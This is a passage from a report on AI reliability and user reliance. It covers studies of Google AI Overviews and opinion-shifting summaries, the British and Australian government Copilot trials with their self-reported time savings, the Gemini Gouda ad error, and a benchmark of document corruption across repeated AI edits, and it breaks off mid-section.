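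Participants looked at the overview for an average of 27.3 seconds and at all ten results together for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. The first result received 9% of the looking time, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages with only links. The two studies used different pages and participants, so the comparison is rough, but the first link now seems to get about as much attention as the fourth or fifth used to.

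The time participants spent on the overview and the links also varied with the task. When they needed a simple fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the links. When they had to interpret and summarise information, they spent 25.9 seconds on the overview and 18.5 on the links, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study had no group without overviews, so it describes attention but can't show what the overviews changed. All the participants had degrees, and about three-quarters were under 29. They could not reword the searches. The researchers left out health and politics, and removed the overviews' source links because they were incompatible with the eye-tracking setup, so participants lost the most direct way of checking an answer.

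People can also check an overview without clicking, for example by seeing the same date in two headlines below it. Click records don't capture this, so Pew's 1% is too low an estimate of how many people check, though it does suggest that few open the cited pages.

### What people say about trust

Thirty-three of the participants in Melbourne also wrote about trust. Fifteen found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the overview, and six had mixed views or saw no difference. On usefulness, 15 favoured the overview and 12 the ordinary results. People who trusted overviews mostly mentioned convenience. The sceptics gave more varied reasons, including hallucination, missing context and the lack of a human author. Four complained that the overview did not cite its sources. The researchers had left the citations out, which may have lowered trust.

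Eight people, about a quarter of the group, mentioned the need to check a summary, including one who trusted the overview but still compared it with the ordinary results. The group was small and highly educated, and people tend to describe their own habits favorably, so these answers are weak evidence of how often the public checks.

Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their trust in AI-generated information at about 3.4 out of 5 before the experiment. Two weeks with or without AI overviews made no meaningful difference to that trust, but they clicked far less when an overview appeared.

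### Summaries that shift opinions

In a separate experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025) tested whether a summary changes what people think. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone assigned a given topic saw the same twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

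The summaries shifted opinions even though they contained only information already in the search results. On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of benefits were 0.38 points more favourable than the control group, and people who saw a summary of harms were 0.40 points less favourable. This left the two groups more than three-quarters of a point apart, although they had the same search results. Each shift from the control group is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small.

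Summaries of harms also changed what people said they intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries of harms, but not its effect on intentions or policy views.

The summary of benefits persuaded people more if they knew less about the subject or trusted AI more. People who phrase their searches as questions see the most overviews, and Xu and colleagues, who audited trending searches, suspect that these people tend to know less about the topic. If they are right, Google shows the most summaries to the people most influenced by them.

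The researchers told the model to take one side, so the experiment doesn't show that Google's overviews are slanted. It also doesn't show that AI authorship caused the effect, because no group saw a summary labelled as a person's work. A summary that repeated one side of the argument might have had the same effect whoever wrote it. Participants could not click the results, had not chosen the topic and answered questions straight after reading. Someone making a real decision about raw milk might read more carefully, and the effect might fade within days.

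### Leaving because the question was answered

A search that ends without a click may be a success for the person searching, although Google's critics often treat it as a failure, at least for the websites involved. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg, reads "six minutes" and closes the page has no reason to visit a recipe site. Search researchers call this "good abandonment". The term long predates AI Overviews, because search engines were already showing weather forecasts, sports scores and extracts from web pages.

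Pew found that people ended their sessions more often on pages with overviews, which would be good news if more of them had found what they came for. Agarwal and Sen's results are consistent with this explanation, since people who saw overviews clicked less and were just as satisfied as people who didn't see them. But that also means the extra clicks can't have been much of a burden for people without overviews.

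In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had trained judges watch recordings of real search sessions to find out how often searches without a click succeed. The judges decided that 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click had succeeded, and that 6.5% of searches with a click had failed. The sample deliberately includes extra sessions that are hard to interpret, such as those on phones or with several queries, so these are not rates for ordinary searching. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which runs its own search engine.

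The researchers then built a model to make the same judgement from behaviour alone. It tends to predict success when someone spends a while on the results page, doesn't immediately scroll down or scan far, and doesn't reword the query. A long stay followed by a reworded query suggests that the person was struggling. On searches without a click, the model's balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 45% for an older rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

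In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own searches, whereas the judges had inferred success from what they could see. The team, from Renmin University and the Chinese search company Baidu, placed a short questionnaire under AI overviews on a commercial search engine and collected ratings for 6,589 searches. They also ran a laboratory study with 31 people.

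Wang and colleagues point out that the old signals have become ambiguous. Researchers would normally count a search as a success if someone spent more than 30 seconds on a page they clicked. After an overview, the same visit may mean that the overview failed to answer the question, or that it interested the person enough to read more. Their system therefore gives a language model the query, the overview and the text of any page the person opened. The model interprets each action separately as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and then predicts the overall rating. The system outperformed existing methods on both sets of data. However, people who answer a pop-up may not be typical, and those who left at once had little chance to answer.

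Both projects measure whether people seem satisfied, not whether they have the right answer. If a swimmer read that Marsh Lane Baths closes at half past nine, believed it and stopped searching, either study would probably count that as a success, even if the baths closed earlier and the swimmer arrived to find the door locked.

### What would show over-reliance

None of this evidence shows how often people over-rely on overviews. Fewer clicks could reflect misplaced or well-placed trust, depending on whether the overview was right. To identify over-reliance, a researcher would have to know that the overview was wrong, that a reasonable check would have exposed the error, and that the person accepted the answer.

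In Oumi's audit, the overview for the Yo-Yo Ma question linked to a page that contradicted it. Researchers could test for over-reliance by putting that question to people with and without the overview. If many more of those who saw it said that Ma had never been inducted into the hall of fame, and had not opened the link, that would be over-reliance in the strict sense. The experiment would need both right and wrong overviews, because people who saw only wrong ones would soon become suspicious. It would also have to count the correct answers that people rejected, since distrusting every overview is no better than relying on them too much.

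Aral and colleagues summarise two experiments in which people tended to follow an AI search tool when it was wrong. These results suggest that such a test would find some over-reliance. The extent of over-reliance is harder to estimate in daily life, where people choose their own questions and care about the answers to different degrees.

A field study would need a record of what each person saw. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that saves the text of the AI summary along with clicks, scrolling and the words under the mouse pointer, which would avoid Pew's problem with pages collected later. The study would also need a great many searches. Agarwal and Sen recorded about 29,000 that triggered an overview, and roughly half of these came from people who could see it. If 1% of the overviews people could see were wrong, only about 150 searches would have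 shown a wrong answer, and in some of those the person would have known better or not cared. Errors that people accept from office assistants are easier to trace, because they can remain in the finished document.

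## Microsoft 365 Copilot in government offices

Governments have published some of the most detailed evidence on how AI office assistants perform at work. In 2024, Britain and Australia gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to thousands of officials and asked how much time it saved, what it got wrong and whether they wanted to keep it. Most wanted to keep it, but the time savings were the officials' own estimates. One British department also watched people work and found that Copilot improved some tasks and made others worse.

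### The 26 minutes a day

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff at twelve British public bodies had Copilot licences from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to about 13 working days over a full year.

Staff estimated their own time savings in a survey towards the end of the trial, and nobody timed the work. They picked a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service averaged the answers, counting each as the midpoint of its range and the top range as 60 minutes. The 60-minute limit may understate what the heaviest users saved. But every answer depended on a guess about how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and the survey had no comparison group. About 17% of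 users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day.

The people who answered the survey were probably keener users than those who didn't. It got 7,115 responses, from about 36% of licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't reply had saved no time, the average saving across all licence holders would be about 9 minutes a day. That is surely too low, but the true average could be well below 26 minutes.

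Usage records are another reason for caution about the 26-minute figure. At the Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day. Using Copilot for the first draft of a long briefing might save that much, but using it to reword an email would not. Survey respondents probably used Copilot more than the average licence holder, so the two figures could both be right, but multiplying 26 minutes by the number of civil servants would be a mistake.

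Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the pilot showed significant productivity gains from AI tools, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. The Government Digital Service, however, advised readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research, and acknowledged that it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved.

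### Subtracting work that nobody used

The Department for Business and Trade collected more detail through diaries that licence holders kept for one week in November 2024. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. The response rate was 32%, and the 300 usable diaries described 1,424 tasks.

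Volunteers received about 70% of the licences but wrote 82% of the diaries. Their overrepresentation matters less because volunteers and randomly chosen staff were about equally satisfied. However, the randomly chosen staff who filled in a diary may have liked Copilot more than those who didn't.

For an ordinary task, the time saved was the estimated time without Copilot minus the time with it. If the person threw the result away, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the department counted all the time spent on the task as a loss.

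Suppose an official uses Copilot three times in a day. A briefing takes one hour instead of an estimated two and a half, which saves 1.5 hours. A summary of a report takes half an hour instead of two hours, but the official discards it. An illustration takes 15 minutes instead of an hour and a quarter, but the official would never have made one without Copilot. Subtracting the time taken from the estimated time without Copilot gives a total saving of 4 hours. After the adjustment, the 30 minutes spent on the summary and the 15 spent on the illustration count as losses, so the total saving is 45 minutes.

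In the diaries, the adjustment made a large difference to some tasks and almost none to others.

| Task | Mean hours saved per task, unadjusted | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting written documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing written documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
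| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The adjusted figures are more realistic, because time "saved" on a picture that nobody needed doesn't become available for other work. But the method undervalues new tasks that turn out to be useful. If Copilot lets someone keep a record of a meeting that previously had none, the record may be worth the time, even though the department counts it as a loss.

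The adjustment also can't correct a bad guess about how long a task would have taken. The department removed some obvious mistakes, including answers given in minutes instead of hours, but it couldn't detect when an official mistakenly believed that a two-hour job would have taken four.

The cross-government survey, which made no such adjustment, was more favourable to Copilot on two of the weakest tasks. Respondents reported saving 19 minutes on creating presentations and 9 minutes on scheduling meetings.

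### What happened when evaluators watched

To check the diaries, the Department for Business and Trade recruited 11 staff and watched them work. Three people with Copilot and three without analysed an invented dataset in Excel and put the results on a PowerPoint slide. Another three with Copilot and two without compared two reports and wrote a short email about them for senior colleagues. A second analyst marked the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

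| Task | Time with / without Copilot (min:sec) | Accuracy with / without Copilot | Quality with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of two reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Short email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Excel analysis | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users finished the summary in less than a third of the time non-users took, and their summaries were better. Their emails were also better, but only 13 seconds faster to write. Their slides were quicker to make but much less accurate, and their Excel analysis was slower and worse. Each group had only two or three people, so one weak Excel user could explain much of a difference, and the department treats the results only as a supplement to the diaries. They are still the only scores for finished work in any of these trials.

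The department was too generous in concluding that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and that bias had therefore had little effect on the time estimates. The results broadly agreed for summaries and emails but not for the other two tasks. The diaries recorded a saving on data analysis, while the people observed took longer with Copilot. For presentations, the diaries showed no saving after adjustment, while the people observed were faster but made more mistakes. Only eleven people were observed, which is too few to tell which source was right.

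Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy. Staff were satisfied with Copilot's help on at least 74% of the data analysis tasks in their diaries, although data analysis was one of the two tasks on which the observed users did badly. Satisfaction was lower for slides (54%) and scheduling (57%). A wrong total in a spreadsheet may look normal, which makes it harder to notice than a badly laid-out slide.

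### Noticing errors and checking for them

In the diary, 22% of respondents said Copilot had at some point presented false or misleading information as fact, 43% said it had not and 11% were unsure. Most of the rest didn't answer. Like the results of the health charities' survey about AI Overviews, these figures are not an error rate, and a person who never checked could truthfully report having noticed nothing. Staff who mostly used Copilot to improve the tone of their own emails said in interviews that they seldom encountered hallucinations, as one would expect when the facts are already in the draft.

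Staff reported spending less time on checks with Copilot than without it for 51% of emails and 48% of meeting records, but more time for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews. A shorter check could mean that Copilot had produced a cleaner draft or that the person had read it less carefully, and the diaries don't show which. Interviewees generally checked Copilot's work before using it, though some were less thorough if they didn't plan to share the result. That is reasonable for rough notes, but less so if the official later uses them to brief a minister.

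The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a larger survey, in which 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Interviewees trusted Copilot most on familiar material, where they could check its text against what they already knew, and were more careful when it drew on the web. They also valued its summaries for catching up after time away. People who missed a meeting need the notes most, but they can't check them against their own memory of it.

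### Australia's trial

The Australian government ran its own trial in the first half of 2024. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), 56 government bodies shared about 5,765 licences. Participants volunteered, and 831 of them answered the final survey. The results were similar to the British ones: 86% wanted to keep Copilot, 69% agreed it made them faster and 61% agreed it improved their work. However, only about a third used it daily.

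Participants estimated that they saved around an hour a day on summarising information, around an hour on preparing first drafts, and slightly less on searching for information. The *Productivity* chapter of the Digital Transformation Agency's full evaluation warns that these figures, which look much larger than Britain's 26 minutes, are probably upper limits because they assume that staff do each task every day. Adding them together would exaggerate the saving further.

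Accuracy was a persistent complaint. Most people in the focus groups had come across inaccuracies or hallucinations, typically believable statements with little evidence to support them. Copilot's search in Teams often returned outdated or irrelevant files, and it couldn't give priority to documents from the user's own team. It attached no more than three source documents to an answer and didn't explain why it had chosen them. Many of these problems come from retrieval, so a better language model alone would not fix them.

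Staff therefore spent part of the saved time checking Copilot's text. Many searched it carefully for hallucinations, and some read whole documents to find errors. Staff also had to rewrite drafts that didn't sound like Australian government documents, and some wouldn't use Copilot for anything important. In a separate survey at the industry department, 60% of participants reported making a moderate to significant number of edits. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that some staff found it took longer to verify and edit Copilot's output than to write a summary or transcript themselves.

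Only a minority had this experience. The Digital Transformation Agency found that 7% of respondents thought Copilot added time to preparing slides, 6% to analysing data, and 3% to summarising information or writing first drafts. For most people, checking seems to have reduced the time saved without eliminating it. However, these are again the staff's own estimates, and they would not include the effects of any errors that nobody caught.

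Managers were also positive, with about 65% of those who answered the final survey seeing gains in their teams' efficiency and quality. But the Digital Transformation Agency reported that in an earlier survey, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output. It is hard to see how managers could judge Copilot's effect on written work if most couldn't tell which work it had produced. A manager reviewing a draft may also not know which paragraphs need the closest reading.

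The Australian Treasury's evaluation of its own trial, which involved 218 staff, was less favourable. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports that only about a quarter of participants were using Copilot frequently by the end of the 14 weeks. Copilot helped with basic administrative tasks but did not meet staff expectations on complex work, which discouraged some of them from using it.

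### Skills, jobs and names

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Unintended outcomes* chapter reports that some participants in the Australian trial feared they would forget how to summarise or write without Copilot, or would no longer develop a deep knowledge of their subject. Others thought a decline in some skills was acceptable. One argued that taking notes would matter less and judging AI output would matter more. However, judging a summary may require the same knowledge that people gain by writing one. Later experiments on critical thinking address this question more directly.

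Participants also worried that less work on notes and minutes would mean fewer administrative jobs. Women hold 75% of administrative and clerical jobs in Australia, and interviewees described the junior posts as an important way into government work for women and other disadvantaged groups. Another concern was dependence on Microsoft. Copilot works only with a Microsoft 365 licence, and agencies might stay with it even if a better product appeared, because it fits so easily into programs they already have.

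Most of these concerns are predictions, several of them from two people in a focus group, and six months is too short to measure a loss of skills or jobs. The complaints about cultural bias are more concrete. Participants reported that Copilot often misspelt First Nations names and places, and one thought it ignored ideas from outside the Western tradition. Such misspellings are minor in most documents but embarrassing in a government letter to the community concerned.

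Copilot also had unexpected benefits. It could turn technical material into plain English and help staff find a suitable tone. The Department for Business and Trade found a similar benefit for neurodiverse staff, who were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. One official with a hearing disability said they could relax a little in meetings because the transcript would include anything they missed.

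### Satisfied staff, uncertain productivity

In the Department for Business and Trade, 72% of diary respondents were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. About 19% skipped the question, so 88% of those who answered were satisfied. But the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. It also interviewed colleagues without Copilot, who had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it.

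These results are compatible, because a tool can make work easier without increasing what an office produces. An official who dreads writing minutes may be delighted to have a first draft, even if the finished minutes go out no sooner. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions described less mental effort and stress, and some called Copilot a "comfort blanket". An employer might reasonably pay for these benefits to staff, but they are not the same as settling more cases or replying to the public faster.

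The benefit also depends on how staff use the time they save. Some staff at the business department spent it on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who saved time said they used it for other work tasks, but nobody measured what those tasks achieved. Twenty minutes saved in small pieces across a day may also be hard to use for anything substantial.

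The lack of evidence for a productivity gain doesn't prove that there was none, because the business department's evaluation could easily have missed a modest one. Productivity was not one of its main subjects, so it collected little data on the question, and only six people without Copilot took part in the interviews about it.

Measured behaviour gives a better idea of where gains might occur. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes a six-month experiment that randomly assigned access to Copilot at 66 large firms and recorded what people did in their office programs. Workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less. The average reduction for everyone given access, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours a week. They also finished documents moderately faster, but their time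 in meetings did not change significantly.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing habits that workers can change alone from those that need other people's agreement. One person can read fewer emails in full but can't shorten a meeting that eight colleagues plan to attend. The explanation fits the government trials, where meeting summaries were popular but meetings continued. It also suggests that larger gains would require offices to reorganise their work.

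Even Microsoft's research leaves the size of the effect on email uncertain. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a study of more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, found that users spent only half an hour less per week reading email and completed documents 12% faster. They replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, so they don't seem to have saved time by ignoring messages. Neither result measures the quality of the replies or documents.

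### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft welcomed the government results. Vivek Puthucode, who manages its public-sector business in Australia and New Zealand, said the Australian evaluation showed that Copilot was popular, made workplaces more inclusive and delivered "significant productivity gains" (Puthucode, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*). Puthucode also stressed how fast the technology was changing and how much users needed training. *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, Microsoft's invitation to a webinar on the British cross-government trial, called the results "compelling".

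The evidence supports the claim about popularity and partly supports the one about inclusion. The claim about productivity goes further than the Australian evaluation's findings, which measured what staff believed they had gained. The evaluation lists this as a limitation.

Training may help staff use Copilot, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Among Australian participants, 75% of those who had received three or more kinds of training were confident with Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had received one. But these figures measure confidence rather than skill, and people who already like a tool are more willing to take courses on it. The British business department found that staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied, while its own training sessions generally made no clear difference. This could mean that self-teaching works better than formal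 training, or that enthusiasts spend more time teaching themselves.

### Evaluations published in 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions ended its trial in March 2025 and published its evaluation in January 2026. The evaluation's main advance was to compare users with staff who had no licence. The department surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users about the time they spent on eight routine tasks, and used a regression to adjust for differences in grade, age, job and attitude to AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Darren Hardman, the head of Microsoft in Britain and Ireland, responded that Copilot "turns minutes saved into impact delivered", according to Civil Service World's *Copilot trial*.

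This estimate is less reliable than the method suggests. It was between 10 and 12 minutes before the department adjusted for interest in AI, and 19 minutes afterwards. The department says enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's benefit. But staff reported their initial interest only after months of using Copilot, so their answers may partly reflect how much they had come to like it. The department acknowledges this problem and the lack of any measurements from before the trial.

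The 19-minute saving also seems to be per task, not per day, because it is the average of the department's separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for finding information. Together, the eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour. They also include 19 minutes saved on scheduling meetings, the task on which the business department's diaries showed the largest loss of time. The comparison group is an improvement, but both groups were still estimating their own time.

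NHS England has since moved from a trial of Copilot to a rollout to 505,000 staff. The trial involved 30,000 people and had a reported saving of 43 minutes per day, according to Constantin (2026) in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. The rollout covers about 25 times as many people as the cross-government experiment.

The product has changed a lot since the British and Australian trials. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a version that uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic and automatically chooses one to suit the task. Users can also hand a whole workflow to the Cowork feature instead of asking for one draft at a time. Spataro says that Microsoft's retrieval system now identifies which files matter and which to ignore, which Australian staff had found Copilot did badly.

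Newer models are likely to do better on the Excel and PowerPoint exercises, so the low marks from early 2025 and the older estimates of time saved don't fairly describe Copilot in late 2026. Having Copilot carry out a whole workflow may save far more time than having it draft an email, but it also leaves the user with more unseen steps to check. The business department designed its observed tasks to fit into one-hour sessions, so repeating them on the current version would take fairly little effort, even with several hundred staff instead of 11.

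## Drafting and editing with AI: errors that reach the finished document

Google's advertising for the Super Bowl in February 2025 included a video for each American state about a small business that used Gemini in Workspace. In the Wisconsin video, the owner of Wisconsin Cheese Mart admits to being a terrible writer (Fortune, 2025), and Gemini writes a description of Gouda for the shop's website. The description included the claim that Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption" (Wisconsin Public Radio). The true figure is much lower. According to McGraw Hill's *Google Corrects Its AI Super Bowl Ad Before the Game* (2025), experts consider cheddar the most popular cheese in the world, and people also eat a lot of mozzarella and Parmesan.

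A user on X called the figure a hallucination. Google replied that Gemini had picked up false information from an online source rather than hallucinating, and McNulty, the shop's owner, agreed that Gemini had not made the number up. The figure appeared on several websites, including Cheese.com and the shop's own, but none cited an original source. Google corrected the advertisement before the game. In the new version, Gemini's text describes Gouda as "one of the most popular cheeses in the world" and gives no numbers.

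Google was right that this was not a hallucination, since pages on the web supported the claim. But a false figure misleads a shop's customers whether the model copied it or invented it. Anyone who checked the Gouda claim on Cheese.com would have found it confirmed, but agreement between several websites is weak evidence when none of them names a source, because they may have copied one another. Every business that publishes such a figure also adds another page that later searches can find.

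Unlike an AI Overview, a generated paragraph on a shop's website appears under the shop's name, usually without source links or a disclaimer. Customers can't tell where a figure in it came from, so the person who asked for the draft has the best chance of catching a mistake. The Gouda claim got far more scrutiny than most product descriptions because it appeared in a Super Bowl campaign.

### Who checks a draft

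Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* reports how carefully these people said they had thought while using it. Each described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. Nearly all respondents used ChatGPT, while 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft programs such as Word and 15% used Gemini inside Google's, so the results are mostly about chatbots.

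Respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples, by which they mostly meant making sure the output was good enough. When they described what they did, 114 of the 319 mentioned checking the output against outside sources. One nurse, for example, compared a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics with the hospital's guidelines. Only 23 respondents mentioned checking the sources that the AI tool itself had cited.

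For each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, the odds that someone reported critical thinking were about half as high. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with odds about 30% higher. People's general trust in AI had no clear relationship with critical thinking after the researchers accounted for these factors, so confidence in the AI for the particular task seems to matter more.

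Some people skipped the checks because the task seemed trivial (55 respondents) or because they had no time (44). One sales representative had to meet a daily quota and used AI to save time. Another 58 found the output hard to check, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. A respondent who wrote marketing copy left verification to another part of the team. That can work if those colleagues know the text came from AI, but most managers in the Australian government trial could not confidently recognise Copilot's output.

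AI also saved less effort on checking than on other kinds of thinking. Respondents said it reduced the effort of understanding and organising information in 79% of the examples where that was relevant, but reduced the effort of evaluating quality in only 55%.

Self-reports like these can show when people believe they are checking and why they don't, but not whether the checks would catch an error. Lee and colleagues noticed that some respondents confused an easier task with less critical thinking, especially when happy with the result. They also make no causal claim about confidence. People may stop checking because they trust the tool, or they may trust it because they checked it many times and found nothing wrong, in which case checking less is sensible. Nobody graded the output, so the survey can't distinguish deserved confidence from over-reliance.

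The survey also can't show whether some Australian officials were right to worry about losing their skills, because its respondents described individual tasks rather than how their abilities had changed over the years. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's older argument that automating routine work leaves people out of practice when something unusual happens, which may well apply here.

### What 20 edits do to a document

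One of Lee's respondents, who used Copilot to study a subject, complained that "inconsistencies evolve and amplify as I keep interacting with the AI". In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested whether inconsistencies build up in documents in the same way. All three work at Microsoft Research, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

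Measuring the damage from an edit normally requires an expert to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of edits that cancel each other out. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. The merged file should have the same content as the original. Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't look back at the earlier version. The researchers ran ten pairs in a row, 20 edits in total.

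The study used 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, film subtitles, music notation and computer code. The documents to be edited were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long, equivalent to roughly 1,500 to 3,750 words of ordinary English. The model also received related files that it didn't need, as an AI assistant in office software might when it retrieves too much.

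A program written for each field then compared the result with the original and scored it out of 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms has no effect because the amount is the same.

The researchers tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. The table shows six of these models. A severe failure is a loss of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits.

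| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The best three models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe this as losing a quarter or half of the content, but the score also falls when content is present but wrong.

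Models generally damaged documents in ordinary language, such as recipes and fiction, more than code and other highly structured files. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with a score of at least 98, which the researchers count as ready for unsupervised work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields.

GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, scoring 91 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 60 on those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Keeping such files out may be difficult with Copilot, which finds extra files by itself. Australian staff said in 2024 that it often found the wrong ones.

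Four OpenAI models did slightly worse when the researchers gave them tools to read and write files and run code. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools could have limited damage by letting a model change a single line instead of writing out the whole file again. But the models still wrote out whole files much of the time, partly because the tasks required them to understand the text and not just sort or search it.

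The paper got enough attention that its authors published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of how well people's work turns out. They add that commercial products can reduce the damage by verifying each step and using specialised tools. This is plausible, and the experiment used a basic set of tools, but the note gives no measurements of how much such products help.

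Few people would reorganise the same file and put it back ten times, so the scores after 20 edits are a poor guide to how AI would handle an ordinary letter or report. The scores after two edits are closer to everyday use, but even after two edits the best three models lost between 3 and 6 points, which is too much for a set of accounts.

Models are also improving quickly. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, a model 16 months newer. Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 4 models, which may well do better. The benchmark is public, so anyone can run it on newer models, or on Copilot and Gemini as people use them in Word and Docs.

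### Mistakes that only a comparison would reveal

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club asks an AI assistant to regroup a 40-line budget by committee. On a first reading, the treasurer will notice a missing heading or an introduction that describes the budget as "groundbreaking". A treasurer who knows the tax rules will also notice a false statement that the club must register for a tax, and one who doesn't can look them up. But if the assistant has changed £640 for court repairs to £460, the budget will still read well, and if it has also recalculated the total, the figures will add up. The treasurer can find the error only by comparing the new budget with the old one.

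Lee's respondents had more reason to check when they knew their subject, but expertise helps less with this kind of error. A lawyer may recognise an invented statute, but nobody can tell from general knowledge what a tennis club paid for repairs.

Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly corrupted content that remained. The treasurer could find a deletion by counting the lines, but that wouldn't reveal the error in the repair bill. So although better models do less damage, a larger share of that damage is hard to see.

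The errors are also rare and large. The models got through some pairs of edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. These large losses account for about 80% of the total damage. An assistant's first few attempts can therefore be a poor guide to how much to trust it. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but GPT 5 finished 16 points behind. Someone who checked two or three edits and found nothing wrong might reasonably become more confident, and Lee's survey suggests that confident people check less carefully.

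Word and Google Docs can both show the differences between two versions of a document. The changes are easy to see when an assistant has rewritten one paragraph, but if it has moved everything around, the software may mark most of the document as changed. Splitting, merging and reclassifying material were also among the most damaging operations in the benchmark, while small wording changes were among the safest. The treasurer would do better to ask for one committee at a time and use a spreadsheet formula to compare the old total with the new.

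### Suggestions that shift opinions

Some assistants suggest the next few words as a person types. The writer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing to ignore them. These suggestions can influence what the writer thinks, even though they seem safer than handing over a whole document because each one is short and easy to reject.

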